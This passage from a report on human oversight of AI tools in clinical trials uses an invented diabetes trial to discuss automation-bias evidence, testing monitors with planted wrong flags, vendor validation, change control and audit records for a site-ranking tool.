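Approval before each action is appropriate when a mistake would be hard to undo or would remove a protection, such as when a tool proposes to close a query about a missing safety test. But the approver needs enough time to review each action. The query agent described earlier may send up to 1,000 messages a week. Approving them at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours, and a data manager who rarely finds a fault will probably start approving them without reading them.

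Supervision suits frequent, low-stakes actions, provided that the supervisor can step in before they take effect. Nobody can recall a message once a site has read it, so the agent could hold each batch for two hours while the data manager reads a sample and, if necessary, stops the batch. Supervision also suits actions that only add protection. An automatic alert to the medical monitor about a possible death should go out without anyone's approval, even at night, because a false alarm would only wake the monitor unnecessarily.

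Reviewing an output after it takes effect is enough if somebody can reverse the effect before it harms anyone. A tool that sorts open queries by topic for a dashboard meets this condition, and reviewing a sample each month would be enough. A tool that reschedules site visits does not, because the original date may have passed before anyone reviews the change.

In the invented trial, the monitor approves each phone call by deciding to make it, and the clinical operations lead approves each extra visit.

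### When the advice is wrong

Human approval protects participants only if the person notices errors. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong.

The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

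Newer experiments found smaller but still substantial effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20), so the training did not fully protect the physicians from the effect of wrong recommendations.

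*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a breast-imaging simulation in which trainee radiologists chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when the AI estimates were correct and 67.3% when they were deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among the junior trainees. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a similar pattern in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

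Some pathology studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), but the 560 include assessments with correct advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to harmful effect in 12 of 5,264 readings with AI (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate was about one in ten when the model was wrong. A sponsor that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors needs the rate among wrong outputs.

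In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the level of support at random, so the cases may also have differed in difficulty. Still, a link to a visit report next to an AI tool's flag could make a wrong flag more convincing to a monitor who does not read the report closely.

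People also reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and US military cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A central monitor may be especially prone to rejecting correct flags. In the silent run, nine of the 20 flagged sites had no serious problem, and a monitor who phones those nine may stop taking the other eleven seriously.

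People can also be misled when a tool gives no output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions. Showing them wrong predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions partly restored it. But clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, apparently because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. This happened among clinicians who were new to AI but not among experienced ones. A monitor could likewise take a site's absence from the top 20 as reassurance.

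Nearly all of these experiments concern diagnosis or treatment, and none involved central monitors, so they are only indirect evidence about trial monitoring. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes for six cases and no patient to question. The hypothetical monitor has 75 minutes for each site and can phone it or request its records, which should make errors easier to catch. But the monitor also works through a list every week for years and seldom learns which unflagged sites had a problem. The size of the effect in trial monitoring is unknown, so sponsors have good reason to measure it in their own reviewers. The studies that planted errors remain relevant as models improve, because a better model makes errors rarer but not necessarily easier to notice.

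### Information, authority and time

The sponsor can check each of the three conditions that Burugupalli and colleagues set in VITAL for effective review: information, authority and time.

The information a reviewer has depends partly on when the review takes place. A person who sees only the final recommendation can reject an implausible one, but cannot tell that the system skipped a data source three steps earlier unless the screen shows it. If the review comes too early, the person has little control over what the system does next. The monitor in the invented example sees the three main indicators and the date of each site's latest entry, but could not tell from them if a quarter of a region's adverse event reports were lost in transfer.

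Information also has to be practical to use. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) notes that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the monitor can accept a flag with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the sponsor is encouraging acceptance. Both choices should take the same effort and require a short reason.

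A reviewer has authority if they can reject the output and the rejection takes effect. The monitor in the example can decide not to phone a site, and can ask the owner to suspend the tool. If a manager counts rejected flags as missed targets, the monitor has this authority formally but not in practice. For an agent, Burugupalli and colleagues would also test whether the pause and stop controls still work during a long sequence of actions.

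Time is the easiest condition to check. The reviews in the invented trial already take 31 hours a week. If the sponsor gives the same monitor a second trial, the reviews will get shorter, even though the written procedure stays the same.

### Testing the reviewers before go-live

The sponsor can test its reviewers by giving them outputs that it knows to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and then counting the changes in each direction. Chanda and colleagues used two measures of this kind, which also work for monitors:

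Relative AI reliance = cases in which the reviewer changed to the tool's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the reviewer was wrong at first and the tool was right

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the reviewer kept a correct answer ÷ all cases in which the reviewer was right at first and the tool was wrong

Ideally, a reviewer would score 100% on both measures. A reviewer who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who always ignores it scores zero on the first and 100% on the second. Either habit can go unnoticed if only overall accuracy is measured.

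For the invented trial, the tester prepares 40 site files from completed trials in which the sponsor knows which sites had serious problems. The monitor and the deputy each read a file and decide what to do, then see the tool's output and decide again. The output is wrong in half the files, with different kinds of errors.

| Planted error | Response the tester hopes to see |
|---|---|
| A sound site ranks third because it entered its data late | The reviewer notices the entry dates and rejects the flag |
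| A site with unreported hospital admissions ranks 150th | The reviewer finds the admissions in the records and escalates despite the rank |
| A site ranks fifth for missing forms, but its real problem is ineligible participants | The reviewer looks beyond the indicators on the screen |
| A note beside a flag cites a visit report that contradicts it | The reviewer opens the report |

Suppose the two reviewers are right at first in 30 of the 40 decisions with wrong output, and keep their answer in 27. Their self-reliance is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. The true uncertainty is greater, because only two people made all the decisions. In the 40 decisions with correct output, they are wrong at first in 12 and change their minds in only six, so although they resist bad advice well, they also dismiss good advice. The sponsor could require reviewers to check the site's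 records before rejecting a flag, and then repeat the test with new files.

Committing to an answer before seeing the tool's output probably protects reviewers' judgement, so this design somewhat overstates how well they perform in normal work, where they see the list first. The tester should therefore also run a session under normal conditions, with a full list of 20 sites, the usual deadline and no warning about which entries are wrong. It should include a list built from incomplete data, with the automatic warning turned off, to see whether anyone notices.

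The sponsor should set the pass marks beforehand, as it does for the tool. Each reviewer will need 20 hours for the 40 files, at half an hour a file. For a tool that only prompts phone calls, a sponsor could reasonably use fewer files and accept a less precise result.

### Whether review is worth its cost

Thirty-one hours a week is about 1,600 hours a year, and some evidence suggests that a human reviewer adds little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of diagnosis and patient management in which physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In one trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it but took longer. Medical Economics reports on a JAMA essay arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together, so a supervising physician might make care worse.

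Ben Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that these oversight policies make faulty government algorithms look legitimate. Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite work on the "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest to an AI system take the blame for its failures. A central monitor who signs off a list that nobody could have checked is exposed to the same blame.

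These arguments are strong when the reviewer sees only what the tool saw. If a monitor reads the score and the indicators and clicks "agree", the sponsor should not count that review as a safeguard and should drop it to save time. The sponsor should also hold the tool's owner, who accepted the remaining risk, accountable for the tool's errors.

These arguments apply less strongly to the review in the invented trial. The JAMA argument covers tasks in which AI is consistently better than people, and nobody has shown this for finding troubled trial sites. The invented tool finds 55% of those sites, and nearly half of its flags are false. The monitor also adds evidence that the tool never had, such as source records and the assigned monitor's knowledge of the site, whereas in a typical diagnostic experiment the physician and the model work from the same written case.

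A better display can also help people review a tool's outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A ranking tool could show how often earlier flags with the same indicators turned out to be real. The gain in the study was modest and the interval wide, so a sponsor should still test whether the display helps its own monitors.

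For low-stakes outputs, the sponsor can reasonably replace approval of each output with review of a sample. It can then spend the time saved on decisions that affect safety or remove checks.

### One flagged site, from alert to action

In the invented trial, site 64 in Poland, which has 14 participants, jumps from 88th to 6th place one Monday. The screen shows three reasons: few adverse events, two missing HbA1c tests and a growing number of unanswered queries.

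The monitor first confirms that the list is usable. It covers all 200 sites, the extract is from that morning, the laboratory file is three days old, and the software is still version 2.1, which the sponsor released. The site last entered data on Friday and has not recently changed protocol version, so none of the conditions for disregarding its rank applies. The site has reported four adverse events, and the safety database contains the same four, so none were lost in transfer.

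The monitor next looks for harmless explanations. At the trial's average rate, 14 participants with this many visits would be expected to have 21 events. At the regional rate, which the monitor has to use for a Polish site, they would be expected to have 14, so the site's four is still very low. The last visit report, nine weeks old, mentions no problems. The site's assigned monitor says an experienced coordinator left seven weeks ago, which could explain the unanswered queries and perhaps some unreported events. The site's blood pressures vary normally, and nothing else suggests invented data. If something had, the monitor would have gone to the quality lead before phoning the site.

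The monitor then checks the source records through secure, read-only remote access, which monitoring may include under clause 3.11.4.1 and which this site allows. In the second participant's notes, the monitor finds a two-night hospital stay for pneumonia that is missing from the safety database. An overnight admission makes the event serious, so the monitor stops reading and phones the investigator, who should have reported it immediately. The monitor also tells the medical monitor within the hour. The investigator judges whether the drug could have caused the pneumonia, and the monitor does not suggest an answer.

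Afterwards, the monitor reads the notes of three more participants and finds two who complained of dizziness, which nobody had entered either. These notes could threaten the blinding, because dizziness can be a sign of low blood sugar and a glucose reading next to it might suggest who takes the drug. The monitor should read only what is needed to confirm the event. If a reading reveals the treatment, clause 4.1.4 on unplanned unblinding applies. If an expedited report requires the treatment code, someone outside the trial team should look it up for that participant only, so everyone else stays blinded.

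The monitor asks the site about its reporting without mentioning that its count of events was too low. Staff told this may start to enter every headache, which would raise the count without showing whether they report the events that matter. It is better to ask, "How do you record what participants tell you between visits?"

The monitor proposes an extra visit to check the records of all 14 participants, and the clinical operations lead approves it for Thursday. The quality lead assesses whether the missed report amounts to serious noncompliance. Nobody suspends enrolment because of the rank, but finding more unreported serious events at the visit could justify a suspension.

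The record should contain the date and version of the list, the site's rank and indicators, the checks, the explanations the monitor considered, the evidence from outside the tool, and who decided what and when. Clause 3.11.4.6 covers decisions on escalated findings. It is also prudent to record the same details, in two or three lines, for flags the monitor dismisses. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a site found to have invented data had been flagged earlier.

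### Unflagged sites and reports that cannot wait

In the silent run, nine of the 20 sites with a serious problem ranked outside the top 20. A monitor who followed only the list would never look at them. Under clause 3.11.4.5.4, monitors may check data against source records by sampling, and the sponsor may need to adjust the sample if earlier results point to poor data. With five random reviews a week among the 180 unflagged sites, the monitor can expect to review one of the nine about every four weeks. If problems turn up more often than that, the tool is probably missing more than it did in testing, and the sponsor should enlarge the sample.

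The choice of sites has to be random, because if monitors pick sites they already suspect, the results will not show how many problems the tool misses. The reviews also have to include some source records, to catch events that a site never entered. To guard against false reassurance, the deputy can mix the five random sites with the flagged ones and hide the ranks until the monitor has taken a first look.

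Safety reporting deadlines apply regardless of the tool's schedule. ICH E2A gives the sponsor seven calendar days to make its first report to regulators of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, and 15 for other serious unexpected reactions. If a tool ran every Monday and the safety physician waited for it, a report that arrived on Tuesday would go unread for six days. In the case of site 64, the monitor works for the sponsor, so to be cautious, the sponsor should count its time from when the monitor read about the hospital stay.

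A tool can still help set the order of work. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (2026) reports that FDA drug-safety specialists consider AI useful for sorting and coding reports, but think its output needs human oversight and quality checks before it informs regulatory decisions. For a triage tool, the sponsor could require a physician to read every report within one working day, however low its priority. Reports of deaths and life-threatening events should go to the physician without passing through the tool.

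Immediate hazards require even faster action. An investigator may depart from the protocol to remove one (2.5.4), and the sponsor should also act promptly (3.13.3). If site staff phone to say that three participants have collapsed after taking tablets from a new batch, the medical monitor acts on the call, even if the site ranks 190th.

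## Bought-in tools and changes after release

The release record for the hypothetical ranking tool applies to software version 2.1. The sponsor did not write that software, and the vendor decides when to release version 2.2. Most sponsors are in this position because they buy their AI tools or receive them as part of a contract research organisation's service. Before go-live, they need to know how far they can rely on the vendor's evidence and what will happen if the software, the trial or the way the tool is used changes.

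### What the vendor's validation can cover

Sponsors have long been unsure how much testing to do on a system that its vendor has already tested. The UK's MHRA Inspectorate (2017) addressed users of vendor-validated products in a post on common inspection findings. According to Pink Sheet's *EMA Clarifies Sponsor's Role In Validating Electronic Systems Used In Clinical Trials*, EMA published an answer after sponsors sent a growing number of queries and inspectors recorded deviations over the issue.

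The European Medicines Agency (EMA) allows a sponsor to rely on the vendor's documents if the sponsor has assessed the vendor's work as adequate. The sponsor may still have to do more testing, based on a documented risk assessment, and it remains responsible for the result. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) repeats this and describes the findings behind it. Some sponsors could not show inspectors adequate evidence that anyone had validated their software. If the affected data are critical, inspectors may recommend that EMA's committee for human medicines disregard them when it assesses the drug. The risk of losing data this way is much higher with an anomaly tool whose flags lead to corrections in endpoint data than with a ranking that only prompts phone calls.

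The notice separates qualification, which verifies that the system's functions work, from validation, which also covers its use by trained people under defined procedures. A vendor can do most of the qualification but not all of the validation, because it does not have the sponsor's monitors, data connections or procedures.

EMA expects the sponsor to know the vendor's quality system and validation work thoroughly, usually through an audit, and not just to receive the vendor's documents. Qualified staff should have enough time for this and should review a suitable number of key requirements and their test cases. If the sponsor records this examination in an audit report, it may have to show that report to inspectors, although under ICH E6(R3) regulators should not routinely request audit reports. The sponsor can avoid having to share the audit report by recording the examination in a separate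 report.

For the invented tool, the work could divide as follows.

| Question | Vendor's evidence | Sponsor's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software calculate the score as designed? | Usually enough | Examine the evidence and repeat a few test cases |
| Do log-in, access control and backup work? | Usually enough | Check its own accounts and roles |
| Does the ranking find troubled sites? | Useful background | Test on known cases, using its own definition of a serious problem |
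| Do this trial's data arrive complete and correct? | None | Test every connection |
| Does the list reveal treatment? | None for this drug | Test on a completed trial of a similar drug |
| Do the monitors notice wrong flags? | None | Test the monitors |

ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineering, argued in comments on draft European manufacturing rules that a company gains nothing by duplicating a vendor's information if that information is fit for purpose. This is a fair point about the first two rows, and EMA's answer allows for it. It does not apply to the other rows, where the vendor has no information to duplicate.

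A sponsor that prefers to do the full qualification itself still needs the vendor's requirement specifications. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) points out that without them the sponsor would not know all the built-in functions. For example, the ranking tool might automatically email a site when its score passes 0.9, and a tester who did not know about this function would not test it. If the tool runs in the cloud, EMA also expects the provider to supply a test environment identical to the live one.

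Nearly the same rule applies when companies also use a signal-detection tool on marketed drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Coordination of pharmacovigilance inspections* makes the marketing authorisation holder ultimately responsible for validation, and lets the holder rely on a vendor's documents under similar conditions.

### What the agreement must secure

The periods in this table are suggestions for the invented tool.

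| Term | What to secure before go-live |
|---|---|
| Validation records | Requirement specifications, test cases, results and known defects for the released version, available for the whole retention period |
| Notice of model changes | Sixty days' written notice of any change to the model, its instructions, its settings or its data processing, with test results; same-day notice of urgent security fixes |
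| Version locking | The sponsor stays on the released version until it accepts the next one, and can run both side by side for eight weeks |
| Logs | Each run's time, version, input files and output, and each user's actions, in a form the sponsor can export |
| Subcontractors | A list of their tasks and data locations, including the supplier of any language model; the sponsor's consent before a replacement |
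| Training on trial data | None without the sponsor's written permission, and no reuse of its test files |
| Incident reports | Within one working day for a security breach, lost data or a defect that may have affected a ranking |
| Inspection access | The sponsor may audit the vendor, and the vendor accepts inspections and shows regulators the validation records |
| Exit | Export of all lists, scores and logs in a usable format, and continued access if the vendor closes or drops the product |

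The annex on agreements in EMA's guideline covers subcontractors, audits, inspections, incidents and the vendor's bankruptcy. It has no terms on locking a model's version or using trial data to train models, so the sponsor has to raise these with the vendor.

Vendors need to report incidents promptly because EU law gives the sponsor seven days to report a serious breach to the authorities. A vendor that investigates for five days before telling the sponsor uses up most of that time. EU inspectors can inspect third parties that hold trial-specific documents, but a standard product's validation file may not count as one, so the contract needs a separate term on inspection access.

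Vendors often want to improve their models with customers' data. Under Annex 2 of ICH E6(R3), consent materials should describe how the trial may use participants' data and who will have access to their personal information. People who agreed to take part in a diabetes trial may not have agreed to help develop a commercial product. Training a model on the trial's data also means that the trial's sites can no longer be used to test later versions. If the vendor retrains the model on confirmed alerts, the model partly learns to repeat its earlier outputs, because sites that the tool never flagged rarely produce a confirmed alert.

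When the tool comes through a CRO, the same company may monitor the sites, run the ranking and report how well the ranking works. According to Mondaq's summary of EMA's questions and answers, a conflict of interest may arise when a service provider performs both a task and its quality control. Under a fixed-price contract, a CRO saves money when the tool flags fewer sites. The sponsor can reduce this conflict by choosing the weekly random sites itself and having its own staff check some of the results. It should keep evidence that it did so. *How can Sponsors Demonstrate Oversight for Delegated Activities?* lists access to the documents the provider holds, a log of that access, and a record of significant decisions, such as meeting minutes.

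### Trade secrets and tests from the outside

Vendors have reason to protect their source code, their model's parameters and sometimes the list of trials they trained it on. A competitor could copy the product, and other customers' data may be confidential. But the sponsor has to defend the tool to an inspector. World Law Group's *EMA’s Notice on validation and qualification of software tools* warns that compliance can be difficult for a sponsor that depends on the vendor to produce the documents.

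The conflict is limited because EMA's notice refers to requirement specifications, test documents, audits and inspectors' access, but does not require source code. A vendor can show confidential documents on its own premises or on a shared screen, provided that the sponsor and inspectors both have this access for the whole retention period. The vendor can also deposit a copy of the software with a neutral third party, who releases it to the sponsor if the vendor goes out of business.

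There is little room to negotiate beyond that. The European Medicines Agency rules out using a vendor's systems in clinical trials if the vendor refuses such access, even if many sponsors use them and they have been on the market for a long time.

A sponsor can learn a good deal about a model without seeing inside it by testing it on known cases and by changing one input at a time. For example, deleting half of a site's adverse events should raise its rank, but giving the site a new number should not affect it. If the new number changes the rank, the model may have memorised individual hospitals.

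The most useful outside test after release, which also takes the least effort, is to rerun the same saved extract. The sponsor submits it each Monday before the live run and compares the list with the previous week's. Version 2.1 always gives the same list for the same data, so any difference means that somebody has changed something. If the tool includes a language model, the sponsor has to compare any difference with the normal variation between runs.

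A sponsor cannot establish through outside tests that the vendor kept the test cases out of its training data, or that the software has no undiscovered functions. For both, the sponsor depends on the specifications and a signed statement of where the training data came from. If the vendor will provide neither, the sponsor can still narrow the intended use, but it should not drop any existing check because of the tool.

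### The change plan

Like the acceptance criteria, the limits for later changes have to be set before the figures are known, so the change plan belongs with the release. The FDA's draft guidance on AI calls for continuing checks on a model's performance, at a frequency that depends on risk, and for triggers that lead to retesting. It uses drug manufacturing as its example and gives no numerical limits. The draft European annex on AI in manufacturing also includes change control and performance monitoring, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

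All the figures in this plan for the ranking tool are invented.

| What the sponsor tracks | Level at release | Limit that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift: entry delays, missing fields, records per site | Distribution in the silent run | Stability index above 0.25 |
| Alert rate: sites new to the top 20 | Four a week | More than eight in a week, or none for three weeks |
| Confirmed alerts | 55% | 15 or fewer of the last 40 flagged sites |
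| Overrides: flags the monitor dismisses | 25% | Below 5% or above 50% over 12 weeks |
| Missed problems found later | Nine in 12 weeks | More than 12 in 12 weeks |
| Saved extract | Same list every week | Any difference |

Input drift means that the data reaching the tool no longer resemble those it was tested on. One common measure is the population stability index. The sponsor sorts the values into groups and compares each group's current share, *a*, with its share at release, *b*:

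PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

Suppose sites entered 70% of visits within a week, 25% within one to three weeks and 5% later. Six months after release, the shares are 50%, 35% and 15%. The index is 0.21, just below the limit of 0.25. That limit is a rule of thumb from credit scoring, so the sponsor should check how far the index moved during the silent run, when nothing was wrong. Some drift is normal, because a trial that has finished enrolling produces different data from one that has just begun.

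The tool lists 20 sites every week whatever happens, so the total number of flags never changes. The alert rate therefore needs to be defined here as the number of sites that are new to the list.

If 55% of flags are still correct, chance alone would produce 15 or fewer confirmed alerts among 40 flagged sites about one time in 50. If the true share had fallen to 35%, the limit would detect the drop about 70% of the time. The limit on missed problems is more sensitive. With an average of nine, chance alone would push the count above 12 in about one period in eight. If the average doubled, the count would exceed 12 about nine times in ten. False alarms are tolerable because they only lead to a review.

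The reviewer has to read these two measures together, because the confirmed share also falls when a trial has fewer troubled sites. If the calls work and the number of troubled sites drops from 20 to 10, the confirmed share will halve to about 28% even though the tool is as good as before. Missed problems will also halve. If the confirmed share falls while missed problems rise, the tool has probably got worse.

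The override rate has both a lower and an upper limit, because a monitor may have stopped checking flags if they dismiss none, or stopped trusting the tool if they dismiss most. Dismissed flags are usually not revisited, so a second person should check a random sample of them against source records.

The tests needed after a change depend on what changed. A security patch needs only a test on the saved extract. A new laboratory or file format needs the connection tests again. A retrained model, a new language model or a new indicator needs a test on the known cases and another silent run. If a new layout alters how the tool explains its flags, the sponsor should repeat part of the reviewer test. EMA expects periodic reviews to consider changes, incidents and open risks both individually and in combination, so several updates that are harmless on their own may together justify a retest.

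### A vendor replaces the language model

Suppose the sponsor has since released version 3.0, in which a language model reads the text of open queries. The vendor rents that model from another company, which announces it will retire the model in ten weeks. The vendor's own program stays the same, and without the notice clause, its version number might also stay the same.

Under EMA's guideline, a sponsor whose vendor releases updates at short notice should evaluate how the vendor tests its releases, strengthen its own reviews, and leave new functions unused until it has validated them or assessed the vendor's documents. The last measure does not work here because the replacement takes over an existing function that the sponsor cannot leave switched off. Guidance on AI agents offers little more, as Burugupalli and colleagues found that existing standards set no minimum requirements for controlling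 changes in how an agent's parts work together.

The sponsor runs the 60 known cases through both versions. The tool finds 33 with the old model and 34 with the new one. Both versions find the same 27 sites, but the new one misses six that the old one found and adds seven that the old one missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rate runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 13 points better with the new version, so the test cannot rule out a noticeable loss. If most of the six lost sites had unreported serious adverse events, and most of the seven new ones had missing forms, the sponsor should regard the new version as worse.

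The two versions then run side by side for eight weeks, which is possible only because the agreement secured an overlap. During this time, the monitor sees only the old list. The tester compares the sites on which the lists differ and checks that the new model still follows the vendor's instructions, which were written for the old model. If the results are poor, the owner can suspend the tool on the day the old model is withdrawn, and the monitor will work from the key risk indicators alone.

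### A protocol amendment changes the visit schedule

Participants in the invented trial see site staff every four weeks. An amendment changes this to every eight weeks, and countries approve it at different times. This changes what the numbers mean, even though the vendor has changed nothing.

If participants have an adverse event every 20 weeks on average and report it at their next visit, sites will record 0.2 events per visit on the old four-week schedule and 0.4 on the new eight-week one. When half the sites have switched, the average across sites is 0.3. A site that is still on the old schedule and reports everything correctly then appears to be missing a third of its events. A tool that compares events per visit will direct the monitor to the wrong sites, so the vendor has to change the calculation to events per week of follow-up.

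The statement of intended use already warns users not to rely on a site's rank for two weeks after the site switches visit schedules, but this period is too short. If each participant's next visit falls eight weeks after the last one, the site will have no scheduled visits for the first four weeks, and some participants will not come until the eighth. After two weeks the tool would still be ranking the site on data from the old schedule. The owner can extend the period to eight weeks the same day, because the change only narrows the intended use.

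The statement also covers only protocol version 3, so the sponsor needs to update it before the first site switches to the new version. EMA expects changes that follow from an amendment to go through the same specification and testing as the original set-up. It also expects the sponsor to decide whether the changes apply to all participants or only to those the amendment affects. No data from the new schedule exist yet, but the tester can simulate them by taking data from a completed trial, deleting every second visit and moving its adverse events to the next one. This shows whether the tool's calculations work on the new schedule, but not whether participants will forget minor events over eight weeks. The key risk indicators are the fallback, so they need the same check. Otherwise, they could fail at the same time as the tool.

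### Site scores in the next trial

A year later, the team planning the company's next diabetes trial asks for the scores and excludes the 20 worst-ranked sites. This is a new intended use for the tool, but nothing has triggered a review because the software is still version 2.1, the data are sound and no limit in the change plan has been exceeded.

The released tool ranks sites by which ones the monitor should look into first this week. The planning team wants to know which sites will perform well in a different trial, perhaps two years from now. A site can rank high because a coordinator left in March, but it may have an excellent replacement by June. Under clause 3.7.1 of ICH E6(R3), investigators should be qualified by education, training and experience, and have adequate resources and facilities. The score measures none of these directly. Clause 3.11.4.2(c) allows centralised monitoring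 to support "the selection of sites" for targeted monitoring, not for a future trial.

In the silent run, the tool also wrongly flagged a larger share of sound sites in central and eastern Europe (six of 40) than elsewhere (three of 140). When the ranking is used for phone calls, the monitor corrects for this by checking the regional average. Using the same ranking as a blacklist would exclude 15% of the region's sound sites and about 2% of the others, and patients near those hospitals would lose access to the trial. Nobody would discover these mistakes, because there would be no record of how well an excluded site would have done.

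The original statement already excludes this use, since it covers only one decision in one trial. But the use is hard to notice. Someone probably exported the list to a spreadsheet, so the owner should check the export log every month and ask the planning team directly whether it is using the scores. When the owner discovers this use, the team should reconsider the rejected sites without the scores.

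The company has good reason to learn from past trials, and it can do so now by using confirmed findings, such as a visit report that records ineligible participants and whether the site corrected the problem. To use the scores, it needs a new statement, a new risk rating and a different test. The test would compare scores from one trial with findings at the same sites in a later trial, including sites that had scored badly.

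### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose site 112 ranked 17th one Monday in March and the monitor dismissed the flag. Two years later an audit finds that the site had enrolled ineligible people, and an inspector asks why nobody acted.

| The inspector's question | The record |
|---|---|
| What did the monitor see? | The list as displayed, with rank, score, indicators and any warnings |
| What data produced it? | The saved extract and laboratory file, with arrival times and record counts |
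| Which software produced it? | Version, model identifier, settings and instructions, and the change log up to that day |
| Was this use permitted? | The statement of intended use and release record then in force, and the site's protocol version |
| Who decided, and were they trained? | Account and access records, training record, reviewer test results |
| Why did they dismiss the flag? | The monitor's note, and the visit report and open issues as they stood that day |
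| Did anyone follow it up? | The centralised monitoring report, later ranks, escalations and visits |
| Was the tool working properly? | That month's tracking figures, and any review they triggered |

The sponsor has to save the list itself, because rerunning the old extract may not reproduce it. The vendor may have retired the model, and even if it is still available, a language model may give a different answer. The sponsor also has to keep the other evidence as it stood that day. If the visit report in the file includes a paragraph added in May, the monitor will appear to have ignored a warning that did not exist in March.

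ICH E6(R3) calls for unambiguous dates and times, for example in coordinated universal time, and for logs that people can interpret. If the laboratory file arrived at 8:30 in one time zone and the tool ran at 8:00 in another, an inspector needs to know both time zones to tell whether the list included data from that file.

With an agent, there are more steps to reconstruct between a request and its result. Burugupalli and colleagues found that few guidelines define how to do this. They suggest the record could include the sources the agent accessed, the tools it used, the decisions it left to people, and the points at which a safeguard or escalation rule took effect. For the agent that queries sites, this means keeping each message with the records the agent opened before writing it.

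The vendor or the CRO will hold some of these records. EMA expects them to be as available as the sponsor's own, and to include the validation documents for versions the trial no longer uses. If the FDA's draft guidance applies to the tool, the sponsor may also have to show inspectors its report on the model's credibility.

The sponsor can test all this before go-live by asking somebody outside the team to pick one site and one week from the silent run and try to answer the questions about data, software and access from the files alone. If answering them takes more than a day or requires a call to the vendor's developer, the sponsor should fix the records before the first real list appears.
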